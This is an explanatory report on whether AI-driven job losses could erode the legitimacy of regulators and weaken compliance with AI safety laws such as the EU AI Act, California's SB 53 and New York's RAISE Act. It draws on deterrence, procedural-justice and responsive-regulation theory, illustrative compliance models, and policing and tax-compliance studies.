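# Declining institutional legitimacy as a threat to enforcing AI safety rules

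## What legitimacy means and who has to obey AI safety rules

AI safety rules are laws and government programs that set out how companies building or using artificial intelligence (AI) should limit its dangers, from help with biological weapons to systems that escape their developers' control. Nearly all of these rules have taken effect since 2025. AI may also take many people's jobs or close off the careers they trained for. If that happens on a large scale, people may stop obeying the authorities that regulate AI.

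Regulators cannot see most of what goes on inside an AI company, so they depend on developers to test their own models, record what they find and report what goes wrong. Rules that require this testing and reporting need a good deal of willing cooperation. LawAI's legal analysis *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) treats incident reports as a guard against "unknown unknowns", meaning dangerous models that a regulator knows almost nothing about.

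Wanting rules, trusting the body that makes them, and obeying them are separate things. A translator who lost her work to AI may want strict limits on the technology, think little of the agency that would set them, and still comply with every rule that applies to her. Wide support in polls for regulating AI is therefore no evidence that any company will file its incident reports.

### Legitimacy, trust and support

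Legitimacy here means the belief, among those subject to an authority, that it has the right to make and enforce rules. The idea goes back to the German sociologist Max Weber, who argued in the early twentieth century that a system of rule lasts only if its subjects believe it is valid, because force and self-interest are not enough. He thought this belief rests on legality in modern states, where people accept an order because an official issued it under properly enacted rules, whatever they think of the official.

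The British political theorist David Beetham objected in 1991 that belief alone was not a sufficient test of legitimacy. He held that power is legitimate when it follows established rules, when rulers and ruled share beliefs that justify those rules, and when the ruled show their consent through their actions. The last condition makes it hard to test whether legitimacy produces obedience, because some obedience would count as legitimacy by definition. Defining legitimacy as belief alone avoids this circularity. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) also uses a belief-based definition, and concludes from it that even a perfectly benevolent AI system could face a full legitimacy crisis.

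Philosophers use the term "normative legitimacy" for a moral right to rule, as distinct from people's belief that a government has that right. Citizens can be wrong about whether their government has it, but it is their beliefs that can explain how they behave. Losing belief in a government's legitimacy isn't necessarily a mistake. If a government neglects people who have lost their jobs to AI, they may have good reason to think it has a weaker claim to their obedience.

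Institutional trust is the expectation that an institution will act competently and in the public's interest. It supports legitimacy, but either can exist without the other. Many people find their tax office slow and error-prone but never doubt its right to tax them. Someone may also trust an AI company's engineers to know their business but deny that the company should set rules for everyone else. Abiri makes a similar point about social media platforms. Their appeals bodies and written policies could make moderation less arbitrary, but did not justify a private firm holding that much power over public speech.

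The political scientist David Easton distinguished between specific and diffuse support. Specific support is approval of current leaders and what they deliver. Diffuse support is a lasting attachment to the political system, which lets people tolerate decisions they dislike. Bad years reduce specific support first, and diffuse support falls only after long disappointment. A government's low poll ratings during a recession therefore don't show that people reject its right to rule.

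### From lost jobs to failed rules

The worry that economic disruption could undo AI safety rules has five links:

1. AI disrupts livelihoods. People lose jobs, hours, pay or prospects.
2. They blame public institutions for it.
3. Their trust in those institutions falls, and so does their belief that the institutions have a right to make rules.
4. The regulated comply less, or voters and legislators withdraw their backing.
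5. The safety rules fail.

Every link in the chain has to hold. Suppose AI does disrupt livelihoods, and suppose, purely for illustration, that each of the four later links has a 70 percent chance of following from the one before. The chance of reaching the end is then 0.7⁴, or about 24 percent. This is not an estimate, since real links are matters of degree and are not independent of each other, but it shows how a plausible story can still be unlikely.

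Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, describes a version of the early links of the chain for AI-driven robots. Companies can deploy the technology faster than governments can notice its effects and respond. The owners of platforms and capital collect the gains early, help for workers comes late, and the change becomes harder to absorb politically. Liu's historical examples are late Tsarist Russia and Weimar Germany, where the number of unemployed more than quadrupled in under three years, passing 6 million by early 1932. He acknowledges that much of the damage came from war and repression in Russia, and from fiscal constraints and an already vulnerable political order in Germany. Both cases also ended in the collapse of a regime, which is far more extreme than a company ignoring a reporting deadline.

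Workers harmed by AI may not blame the agency that regulates it, though that link is the one people most easily take for granted. Liu points out that automation can take over tasks within a job before it removes the job, and the first signs may be lower wages or shorter hours. Workers in that position may not connect their troubles with AI at all. Others may blame the AI companies, which could leave the regulator more popular than before. Something similar happened with social media, where, according to Abiri, platforms that lost the public's confidence faced the prospect of tighter regulation.

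Abiri links lost legitimacy to failing rules by asserting that voluntary compliance, cooperation and durable policy all depend on public recognition. He bases this on earlier research, notably psychologist Tom Tyler's work on why people obey the law, and does not test it himself.

### Disobedience and withdrawal

Abiri's phrase covers two different failures. In one, those subject to a rule break it, as when a developer hides a dangerous test result or a business passes off its chatbot as a person. In the other, the rule fails even though nobody breaks it, because voters stop caring about it, legislators repeal or delay it, or the agency in charge never gets the staff to enforce it.

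Governments have already withdrawn or delayed some AI rules. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts that President Trump rescinded President Biden's 2023 executive order on safe and trustworthy AI on 20 January 2025, so the order ended without developers having to defy it. In Europe, legislators have postponed the AI Act's rules for certain "high-risk" systems until December 2027, and for those inside regulated products until August 2028, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). But anger over lost jobs does not seem to have driven the American retreat. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank study, attributes Washington's opposition to state AI laws to concern about overregulation and its effect on AI development. Political support for safety rules can evidently disappear, but these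 cases do not establish whether economic disruption would cause that.

A legislature can withdraw support less visibly by underfunding the enforcer. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 staff in the European unit that evaluates the most advanced models. Without enough money for such a unit, the fines remain law but companies are less likely to ever pay them, and the withdrawal of support starts to cause disobedience.

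### The rules as of December 2026

The European Union's AI Act has the widest reach. Its duties for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, began to apply in 2025, but the European Commission gained the power to investigate, order corrections and impose fines only on 2 August 2026, as Soares reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026). The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the duties. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep documentation for regulators and business customers, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, such as chemical or biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control. Fines can reach €15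 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). It applies to developers of "frontier" models, which are models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation.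 LawAI's lawyers find the reporting duty narrow because, if a foreign state stole a model's weights (its trained parameters), the developer would have to report the theft only if it led to death or injury. A company can therefore fully comply with SB 53 and tell California very little. An executive order has since directed a state agency to recommend amendments.

New York's RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education) will take effect on 1 January 2027, with the same two thresholds as California's law. Davis Polk's law-firm guide, *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* (2026), lists the main differences between the two laws. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, or 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury, and repeat violations can bring penalties of up to $3 million. Large developers will also pay for the law's administration,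 which should give the new oversight office some protection from hostile state budget cuts. The state opened registration on 10 November 2026, and its attorney general announced an enforcement unit a week later, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, SB 315, which takes effect in 2027.

US federal policy is less clear. In Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), President Trump told agencies to design a voluntary testing framework. Developers can give the government access to "covered frontier models", which the National Security Agency identifies by their hacking ability, for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order expressly bars interpreting this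 as a mandatory license. The White House finalized the framework in August but had not published it a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In early November, officials declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

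Observers disagree about whether companies are free to refuse to take part in the testing program. The Congressional Research Service worries about gaps in coverage if major developers decline. But Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system, and the Congressional Research Service also notes that the administration has separately made the AI company Anthropic suspend access to an advanced model. The program's secrecy is another legitimacy problem. Abiri argues that people who cannot see the reasons behind an AI system's decisions cannot regard its authority as rightful. Abiri is writing about algorithms, but the same problem arises in a testing program with unpublished terms.

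### Who has to obey

Most safety duties fall on frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Twelve companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report*). Because frontier developers are few, they are a chokepoint, a stage at which supervising a few actors replaces supervising many.

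Businesses that deploy AI are far more numerous, and for now their new duties mostly concern disclosure. In the EU, people must be told when they are dealing with a chatbot, and deepfakes need visible labels. The maximum fine for companies is the same as for model providers, with some leniency for smaller firms, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more transparent AI* (2026). National authorities police most of these systems, and the Commission concedes that enforcement will depend on member states giving those authorities enough resources.

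Publishers of open-weight models release trained parameters that anyone can download and run. A regulator can hold the publisher to its duties at release, but afterwards safety depends on whoever runs the copies. LawAI also expects more efficient training to produce models that outperform today's best while staying under the legal threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so the threshold may stop covering these publishers.

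Individual users have few duties specific to AI safety. They are still bound by general criminal law, and Executive Order 14409 directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Individuals also matter to enforcement because they can report problems. The AI Office has opened a complaint tool for the public and a confidential channel for whistleblowers at AI companies, and New Yorkers will be able to file incident reports themselves. People who have lost confidence in an authority may not report problems to it.

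Few of the people whom AI might put out of work are among those with the heaviest duties under AI safety rules. A laid-off paralegal cannot violate the RAISE Act. Her disillusionment could make a frontier developer disobey only indirectly, such as through the developer's own employees or a political climate in which the company no longer expects a penalty. She can, however, vote for a candidate who promises to scrap the law, or download an open-weight model and ignore any conditions attached to it. Mass economic anger can therefore lead fairly directly to withdrawn political backing and misuse by individuals, but much less directly to defiance by the companies that the safety rules chiefly target.

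## Theories of why people and firms comply

Whether a loss of legitimacy changes people's behavior depends on why they were obeying. A developer that reports incidents only to avoid a fine will keep reporting them as long as it expects the fine, whatever it thinks of the regulator, but one that reports them because it accepts the regulator's authority might stop once it no longer does. Social scientists have developed their theories of compliance mostly by studying taxpayers, people dealing with the police, and firms in older regulated industries, and the theories differ a good deal on what economic disruption would do to compliance.

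### Fear of penalties

The economist Gary Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, treated lawbreaking as a choice like any other. In his model, a person commits an offense if she expects more utility (the value she places on an outcome) from it than from using her time and money in some other way. If the offense brings in Y, the punishment is equivalent to losing f, and the chance of conviction is p, then its expected utility is

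pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y)

In Becker's model of deterrence, raising either the probability of conviction or the severity of punishment lowers the expected utility of an offense, so people commit fewer offenses. Becker meant the model to cover tax evasion and white-collar crime as well as burglary.

Becker grouped other motives into one catch-all variable, which includes a person's willingness to break the law and the income she could earn legally. Including legal income makes it harder to attribute lawbreaking to lost legitimacy. If AI reduces what people can earn from honest work, Becker's model implies more offenses even if nobody's opinion of the government has changed.

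In 1972 Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo applied this reasoning to income tax, in a model that Rablen, another economist of taxation, considers little more than a special case of Becker's. Sandmo, in *An Evasive Topic*, later went back over it. A taxpayer decides how much income to hide. On each hidden dollar she saves the tax rate t if nobody notices. If the tax office does notice, she pays a higher penalty rate θ instead, and so loses θ − t. Her expected gain per hidden dollar is

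(1 − p)t − p(θ − t) = t − pθ

and she will hide at least some income whenever t is greater than pθ. Suppose the penalty rate is twice the tax rate. Then anyone who puts the chance of getting caught below one half should cheat. Since tax offices audit well under 10 percent of taxpayers, the model seems to imply that almost everyone evades tax.

Critics have concluded that the model leaves out something important, such as honesty, but Sandmo is less sure. Taxpayers may greatly overestimate their chance of getting caught, and employers in most Western countries report wages directly to the tax office, so p is close to 1 for their employees. Many people who look honest may have no opportunity to cheat. He does show how to add honesty to the model, by assuming that hiding income gives the taxpayer a bad conscience. She then evades only if t exceeds pθ by some further amount, which he calls a "conscience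 tax". In this version, conscience affects whether people cheat, but those who do cheat respond to audits and fines just as they did before.

### Fairness, and whether others obey

Tom Tyler, on whose work Abiri relies, argued in *Why People Obey the Law* (1990) that people comply mainly because they regard legal authorities as legitimate and generally fair, and less because they fear punishment. People's own moral standards matter too, but he concentrated on legitimacy because authorities can do more to change it. In his account, legitimacy comes largely from procedural justice, the perceived fairness of how an authority makes decisions. Tyler et al., in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, divide procedural justice into fair decision-making, where people get a hearing from someone neutral, and fair treatment, where officials show respect and earn trust.

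If Tyler is right, people who lose their jobs to AI feel less obliged to obey the law when officials ignore them or seem to have decided everything with the AI companies beforehand, not because of the job loss itself. A government could therefore keep most of its legitimacy through a bad slump if displaced workers felt that it had listened to them.

Different parts of legitimacy may also affect behavior in different ways. Pósch's (2018) thesis on policing, *Procedural Justice Theory and the Black Box of Causality*, links a felt duty to obey with compliance, and a sense of shared values with willingness to cooperate. AI regulators need compliance from developers and cooperation from whistleblowers and the public.

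Tyler's account says little about what other people are doing. The political scientist Margaret Levi made that central to her theory of quasi-voluntary compliance, which she developed in a 1988 book on taxation. People pay by choice, she argued, but on condition that the government keeps its side of the bargain and makes others pay too. In a later restatement, Levi (2019), in *Trustworthy Government and Legitimating Beliefs*, distinguishes three cases:

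- Someone who thinks the government neither trustworthy nor legitimate complies only under coercion.
- Someone who thinks it trustworthy complies if she believes it will make free-riders comply.
- Someone who thinks it both trustworthy and legitimate complies without coercion, and without any assurance about others.

Levi calls a government trustworthy if it keeps its promises, decides fairly and delivers services. To be legitimate, it also needs a widely accepted justification for its power. Many French-speaking Canadians who resisted military service during the world wars thought their government lacked both qualities. They believed it had broken promises about bilingual education and had no constitutional right to conscript them unless someone invaded Canada.

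Levi applies her theory to the United States and Britain, where she argues that technological change and policymakers' indifference to its effects have left many people feeling that government does not deliver what they need and deserve. This damages the government's trustworthiness first. Her distinction between trustworthiness and legitimacy suggests that generous payments to workers displaced by AI might persuade them that the government keeps its promises, but would not settle whether it had the right to let the companies go ahead. Under her theory, people who trust the government but doubt its legitimacy will keep complying only while they see it catching cheats.

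### Power and trust together

In *Enforced versus voluntary tax compliance*, Kirchler, Hoelzl and Wahl (2008) tried to combine deterrence and trust in one model of tax compliance, the "slippery slope framework". They define power as taxpayers' perception of how well the authorities can detect and punish evasion, and trust as institutional trust, especially in the authorities' good intentions. Enough of either can produce high compliance, which is enforced when it comes from power and voluntary when it comes from trust.

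A loss of public trust in the tax authorities greatly reduces compliance when their power is weak, but has no effect when their power is at its maximum, because they can then force everyone to pay. Kirchler and his coauthors add that no real tax office has maximum power or maximum trust.

Power and trust also affect each other. When trust falls, taxpayers see a routine audit as a hostile act and feel entitled to hide more. The tax office then audits them more thoroughly, which they take as proof of unfair treatment, and trust falls again. The office also loses power, because fewer people will tell it about cheats. Trust and power can also strengthen each other, but Kirchler and colleagues expect this to be much harder, since trust is easier to lose than to gain.

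Whether tougher enforcement helps or hurts may depend on what it looks like to the people on the receiving end. A later version of the framework, which *The impact of powerful authorities and trustful taxpayers* (2019) describes, separates coercive power from legitimate power. Punishment that people experience as mere coercion should erode their trust, whereas expert and transparent enforcement should build it. (The study's own survey fitted this only in part, as Austrians who saw their tax office as more coercive trusted it slightly more.)

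### When the regulated party is a company

The theories so far concern individuals. The best-known theory of why companies comply comes from *Responsive Regulation* (1992), in which Ayres and Braithwaite wanted to end a stale argument between people who thought firms obey only under threat and people who trusted persuasion. John Braithwaite had spent years observing nursing home inspections and interviewing coal mining and pharmaceutical executives. He saw nursing home managers agree to costly improvements in places where the authorities never prosecuted anyone. He also met managers who would cut any corner to save money, and many who behaved in both ways at different times.

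A regulator facing such a mixture cannot know in advance which kind of firm it is dealing with. Ayres and Braithwaite recommend tit-for-tat, a strategy from game theory. The regulator begins by cooperating, punishes the firm if it cheats, and forgives it once it reforms. A firm that cares only about money then has no financial reason to cheat. Braithwaite thought that treating a firm with a conscience as a crook would destroy its good will, and tit-for-tat avoids this. They cite an estimate Chester Bowles made from his time at the American price control office during the Second World War. About 20 percent of firms would obey any rule unconditionally, and 5 percent would try to evade it. The other 75 percent, like Levi's quasi-voluntary taxpayers, would probably obey, provided the threat to the dishonest 5 percent was credible.

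To make the threat credible, Ayres and Braithwaite want regulators to have a pyramid of sanctions. In their example, it runs from persuasion at the base through warning letters, civil fines, criminal prosecution and suspension of a license to permanent loss of the license. Regulators do most of their work at the base because firms know that heavier sanctions can follow. If the only serious sanction is to close a company down, politicians will rarely allow it, and the company knows this. A bold company can also profit from breaking the rules if even the heaviest sanction is small.

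California's AI law appears to have the second problem. Its maximum penalty per violation is less than 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue. Delaying a model by a month to comply could easily cost such a company more than that. The law otherwise resembles what Ayres and Braithwaite call enforced self-regulation, in which a firm writes its own rules and the state punishes it for breaking them.

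In this theory, legitimacy keeps enforcement near the base of the pyramid. Valerie Braithwaite (2007), in *Responsive Regulation and Taxation*, argues that a tax authority that is legitimate and takes the democratic will seriously can usually win compliance without coercion from the top. However, Mascini (2013), in *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?*, notes that regulators have found gradual escalation challenging in many respects. Baldwin and Black (2007), in *Really Responsive Regulation*, object that regulators must respond to more than a firm's attitude. This objection plausibly applies to AI. A developer may miss a dangerous capability because nobody yet knows how to test for it, and neither fines nor fair treatment would help with that.

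### A single inequality

Much of this fits into one rough formula. Suppose an actor complies when

c ≤ pF + wL

where c is the cost of complying, p the chance of getting caught and F the penalty. L is the legitimacy of the authority in the actor's eyes, from 0 to 1, and w is the weight the actor gives it. One can read w as the most that someone would pay, with no threat at all, to obey an authority she considered fully legitimate. Becker's theory concerns pF, and Tyler's mostly concerns wL, which does the same job as Sandmo's conscience tax.

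In a simple example, the costs of complying are spread evenly from 0 to 100 across a population, and the expected penalty, pF, is 20. Everyone whose cost is at most pF + wL complies, where L is legitimacy and w is the weight given to it. Because costs are spread evenly, pF + wL is also the percentage who comply. The example sets w at 50 for people who care about legitimacy and at 5 for firms that mostly weigh costs against penalties.

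| | People who care about legitimacy (w = 50) | Calculating firms (w = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance when L = 0.8 | 20 + 40 = 60% | 20 + 4 = 24% |
| Compliance when L = 0.4 | 20 + 20 = 40% | 20 + 2 = 22% |
| Expected penalty needed to undo the fall | 40 | 22 |

When legitimacy (L) halves, the first group's compliance drops by a third, and the regulator has to double the expected penalty to restore it. The calculating firms hardly react. Their compliance is poor only because the penalty is low. Raising the expected penalty to 56 would bring them to 60 percent at the original level of legitimacy.

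The formula leaves out how its parts affect each other. Doubling the expected penalty means twice as many investigations or fines twice as large, and Kirchler and colleagues warn that people may resent this. If tougher enforcement lowered L further, from 0.4 to 0.3, compliance in the first group would reach only 55 percent.

### How violations can snowball

A gradual decline in compliance can become sudden when enforcement capacity is limited. As a first approximation, Becker measures enforcement activity by the number of offenses that end in conviction, which is the number of offenses times the probability of conviction. A regulator with a fixed staff can secure only so many convictions, so each new violator lowers the chance that the others will get caught.

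Let the penalty F be 100, and suppose the regulator can punish at most 8 percent of the population it oversees. If a share v of that population is violating, each violator's chance of punishment is p = 0.08/v, capped at 1. Costs are again spread evenly from 0 to 100.

If wL = 50 and a shock has led 40 percent of people to violate the rule, then p is 0.2 and the expected penalty is 20. Adding 50 gives 70, so everyone with a cost of 70 or less complies and only 30 percent still violate. With fewer violators, the regulator catches a larger fraction of them, and the violating share falls to 23 percent, then to 16 percent, then to zero. It also falls to zero from any other starting point, so full compliance is the only stable state.

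If wL falls to 40 and 40 percent are violating, the expected penalty is still 20, but the total is only 60, so 40 percent go on violating. The population gets stuck at this level if violators ever exceed 20 percent. At 25 percent, for example, p is 0.32 and the total is 72, so 28 percent violate in the next round, and the share keeps climbing toward 40. If violators reach only 15 percent, the share shrinks back to zero.

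The drop in legitimacy does not show in the compliance figures at first, because a population that fully complies at wL = 50 will still fully comply at wL = 40. But at the lower value, the population can no longer recover from a large shock, such as a court ruling that halts enforcement for a few months.

A budget cut can do the same damage as a loss of legitimacy. With wL still at 50, reducing the share of people the regulator can punish from 8 to 6 percent creates a second stable state in which 30 percent violate. Extra staff can make up for lost legitimacy. At wL = 40, raising the share from 8 to 10 percent makes full compliance the only stable state again. The people in this example care only about their own risk of punishment. If they also resented obeying while others got away with violations, as Levi's theory suggests, fewer violators would be enough to push the group toward the high-violation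 state.

All the numbers in both examples are illustrations, not estimates.

### Does legitimacy matter for a few closely watched companies?

Snowballing requires a large group, and there are only about a dozen frontier developers. A regulator with so few companies to watch could investigate all of them, which would bring it close to maximum power, the point at which trust stops mattering in Kirchler's framework. The developers would be like Sandmo's employees, who report their wages honestly because the tax office already knows what they earn. In the tipping example, a regulator that can punish more than a quarter of those it oversees obtains full compliance even if legitimacy is zero. With twelve companies, that means being able to punish four. Companies may also give legitimacy little weight, since their boards answer to shareholders. On this view, the way to respond to public disillusionment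 is to keep funding inspectors and make fines large enough to deter violations.

The opposing view focuses on how the regulator finds out about violations. Employers report their workers' wages to the tax authority, but only insiders can reveal what an AI company's internal tests found. Ayres and Braithwaite report that nursing home inspections in the United States and Australia seldom passed without a useful tip from staff. Safety managers at coal mines would privately show the inspector a hazard that head office had refused to pay to fix, and ask the inspector to insist on it. Inspectors who came across as friendly persuaders learned more than those who behaved like police. If engineers at an AI company saw the regulator as a tool of one political party or of a competitor, fewer of them would talk to it.

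In the formula, p would then depend on L. Suppose F is 100 and a fall in L from 0.8 to 0.4 discourages enough insiders from speaking up that p falls from 0.6 to 0.3. With w still 5, compliance among the calculating firms drops from 64 to 32 percent, almost entirely because detection is less likely. The penalty may also depend on legitimacy, because a regulator without political backing will hesitate to impose its largest fines.

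Companies that do not respect a regulator are also more likely to look for legal ways around its rules. Kirchler and colleagues think coercion may limit illegal tax evasion but can do little about legal avoidance, which they consider by far the greater problem. California's narrow definition of a reportable incident leaves AI developers plenty of room for similar avoidance. A developer that accepted the state's authority might report a near miss that the law does not cover, while a resentful one would report only what the law required.

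Those who doubt that legitimacy matters can reply that insiders don't need to believe in the regulator to inform on their employer. Ayres and Braithwaite themselves observed that informants often act partly because they fear punishment if they don't, and a government could also pay them. Regulators could send in their own auditors too. Such measures can probably replace willing help more fully for some duties than for others. A very large training run needs so many chips and so much electricity that a government could detect it with little cooperation from the company. Outsiders would find it much harder to tell whether a company's engineers seriously tried to find out what their model could do, so a loss of legitimacy would probably do the most harm there.

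## Experiments and meta-analyses on whether legitimacy changes compliance

Nobody has run the ideal experiment, which would lower a regulator's legitimacy in the eyes of a random half of the people or companies it oversees, then compare how many in each half broke the rules. Researchers have instead asked people what they think of an authority and whether they obey it, trained police officers to treat people more fairly, varied the wording of letters to taxpayers, and followed factories through years of inspection records. Most of this work concerns individuals, mostly in their dealings with the police.

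### Beliefs and lawbreaking among individuals

Many surveys have compared people's views of legal authorities with their lawbreaking, enough for researchers to combine the results in a meta-analysis. Walters and Bolger (2019), in *Procedural justice perceptions, legitimacy beliefs, and compliance with the law*, pooled 196 correlations from 64 studies and 95 samples, covering about 112,000 people. (A correlation of 0 means that two things are unrelated, and 1 means that they rise and fall together perfectly.) They calculated results for all the studies together and separately for the longitudinal ones, which followed the same people over time.

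| Correlation between | All studies | Longitudinal studies |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural justice and legitimacy | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Legitimacy and compliance | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Procedural justice and compliance | 0.10 | 0.06 |

People who think officials treat others fairly are much more likely to consider those officials legitimate, but that belief is only weakly correlated with obeying the law (0.14). If half of a population obeyed a rule and half considered the authority behind it legitimate, a correlation of 0.14 would mean that 57 percent of those who considered it legitimate complied, compared with 43 percent of everyone else. The correlation is often even weaker among ordinary adults. It was below 0.10 in 20 of the 27 countries that Walters and Bolger included from the 2010 European Social Survey.

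In a survey taken at a single sitting, a respondent in a bad mood may rate the police as less fair and less legitimate and also admit to more offenses, so the answers correlate even though none caused the others. Measuring beliefs first and behavior months or years later reduces this problem, so Walters and Bolger ran a separate path analysis on the longitudinal samples, which estimates each link while holding the others constant. The path from legitimacy to compliance was 0.215, and the direct path from procedural justice to compliance was −0.007, effectively zero.

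The path from procedural justice to legitimacy was 0.323 and the path from legitimacy to later compliance was 0.215, so the indirect effect was about 0.07. That accounts for all of the small correlation between procedural justice and later compliance, which is why the direct path vanished. The pattern fits Tyler's theory that fair treatment works by building legitimacy. It may also arise because beliefs about legitimacy last, whereas impressions of how officials behave change from one encounter to the next and so predict less about behavior years later. A study of Australian tax offenders measured compliance six years after asking about fairness, but only four years after asking about legitimacy.

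However, only 12 samples were longitudinal, and only five of those measured all three things. Of the seven that related legitimacy to compliance, five followed children, teenagers or young delinquents, one followed Dutch prisoners, and one followed the Australian tax offenders. Walters and Bolger found signs that some weak results had gone unpublished, and correcting for this lowers the correlation from 0.23 to 0.19.

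Another doubt, suggested by Walters, is that the legitimacy questions may simply measure general hostility to authority in reverse. A boy who resents his teachers, parents and the police at 15 may well commit more offenses at 17, but this would not show that a law-abiding adult who loses faith in the government after a layoff will start to break rules.

Even if legitimacy causes the whole correlation, a fall in legitimacy of one standard deviation would lower compliance from 50 percent by about 7 percentage points using the pooled correlation, or 11 using the longitudinal path. If 95 percent of people complied beforehand, the drop would be 3 to 5 points. A fall of one standard deviation would be very large, since it would bring the average person down to a level that only about a sixth of people are now below.

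These figures could be too low. Survey questions measure both belief and behavior imprecisely, which weakens the observed correlation between them. The studies also compare people who live under the same authorities at the same time, so they cannot capture how noncompliance might encourage more noncompliance if everyone's belief in their legitimacy fell together.

### The dispute over causation

Police departments in the United States had begun to adopt procedural justice to reduce crime when the criminologists Nagin and Telep questioned whether anyone had shown that it works. *Procedural justice and legal compliance* (Nagin and Telep, 2020) updates their objection, first published in 2017. They accept that people who feel fairly treated by the police also tend to regard them as legitimate and to obey the law. But they found no evidence that a policy of treating people more fairly changes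 what those people believe and, in turn, what they do.

Tyler replied in 2017 that experiments and other causal studies from outside policing were already strong enough to justify reform. Nagin and Telep noted that he agreed with them that such evidence was scarce for the police themselves, so they disagreed mostly about how frankly to tell policymakers. They also say they are not just asking for more randomized trials. In their view, people's beliefs about the police build up over a lifetime, from history, culture, community and family, and one courteous traffic stop can hardly change them. If they are right, a single bad year of layoffs might not destroy legitimacy, but a long slump that people talked about at home and at work could.

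Nagin and Telep are especially skeptical that fair treatment reduces violence and theft, because laws against these have been seen as legitimate for so long. That argument is weaker for AI rules. Hardly anyone grows up believing that it is wrong to report an incident a day after a 15-day deadline, so a developer's opinion of the authority that set the deadline might matter more.

Pina-Sánchez and Brunton-Smith (2020), in *Reassessing the Relationship between Procedural Justice and Police Legitimacy*, reanalyzed interviews with 1,354 American young offenders, aged 16 on average, who answered the same questions in seven waves. Their statistical model separated lasting differences between offenders from changes in the same offender over time. If fair treatment builds legitimacy, an offender who sees the police as fairer than he usually does at one interview should think them more legitimate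 at the next. This rarely happened. Most of the familiar correlation between perceived fairness and legitimacy came from lasting differences between offenders, and from the tendency of those who thought the police legitimate at one interview to think so at the next. The analysis would miss effects that faded before the next interview. It also concerns only how legitimacy arises, not whether legitimacy makes people obey.

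A randomized trial can deal with lasting differences more convincingly. *Reforming the police through procedural justice training* (Weisburd, Telep and colleagues, 2022) reports one in Tucson, Houston and Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers paired up 28 officers with similar backgrounds and picked one from each pair to receive 40 hours of training in procedural justice. The others had half a day on tactics for hot spots, which are single blocks with a great deal of crime. The researchers then assigned 120 hot spots at random to the two groups.

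Observers who rode along, without knowing who had taken the training, saw the trained officers listen more and show more respect. These officers also made over 60 percent fewer arrests. Recorded crime on their streets fell by 14 percent relative to the comparison streets during the nine-month trial, and residents were less likely to say that the police harassed people or used too much force.

However, residents' belief in the legitimacy of the police did not change measurably, whether they were asked about their own street or the whole city. Weisburd and colleagues conclude that their results do not support Tyler's account of how fair policing reduces crime. They suggest that legitimacy may not have changed partly because untrained officers still did about half the policing on these streets in Tucson and Cambridge, and about two fifths in Houston. The fall in crime is also uncertain, since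 calls from the public dropped by less and the difference could be due to chance.

The trial is good evidence that police can treat people better without crime going up. It is not evidence of what happens to compliance when legitimacy falls, because the trial did not change legitimacy.

In a survey experiment, researchers can manipulate legitimacy more strongly by describing an officer who is plainly kind or plainly rude. In *Evaluating the causal mechanisms from procedural justice to police legitimacy and compliance*, Nivette and Vegt (2025) had a representative sample of 2,003 American adults read about a traffic stop. Respondents who read about better treatment thought the police more legitimate but were no more inclined to comply. After asking respondents to explain their answers, the researchers became less sure that better treatment had increased legitimacy.

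In vignette experiments like these, a reader told about a rude officer may also imagine a different driver or a rougher neighborhood, and respond to that. Nivette, Nägel and Stan (2024), in *The use of experimental vignettes in studying police procedural justice*, recommend placebo tests to detect this, and including ordinary encounters for comparison with the extreme ones. Pósch reached conclusions more favorable to Tyler's account from several randomized experiments, mostly with online participants in the United States and Britain. In those experiments, perceived fairness accounted for much of the effect of a police encounter.

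In *The Limits of Procedural Justice* (2019), the policing scholar David Thacher argues that researchers have concentrated on how officials use their power and neglected what they use it for. In Chicago, a police chief who embraced procedural justice wanted officers to explain each street stop politely, and recorded stops roughly tripled in his first two years. Milwaukee's police also wanted to stop more people, but surveys there had found that support for the department depended on how a stop ended, for example with a ticket or a search. The department told its officers to give warnings where they could.

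Thacher's examples give reason to doubt that governments can keep their legitimacy through an AI slump by listening respectfully to displaced workers. Workers who get a courteous hearing but no help may judge the government by the lack of help. Companies may likewise judge a polite regulator by rules they consider pointless.

### Taxpayers' intentions and taxpayers' money

Taxpayers resemble AI developers more than drivers do, because they have to report on themselves. *Trust and power as determinants of tax compliance across 44 nations* (Batrancea, Nichita, Olsen and 56 coauthors, 2019) is the largest test of the slippery slope framework. It gave 14,509 people scenarios in which the tax authorities differed in how trusted and how powerful they were. More trust and more power each raised participants' stated intention to comply, in both rich and poor countries. Trust mostly increased willing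 compliance, while power mostly increased enforced compliance.

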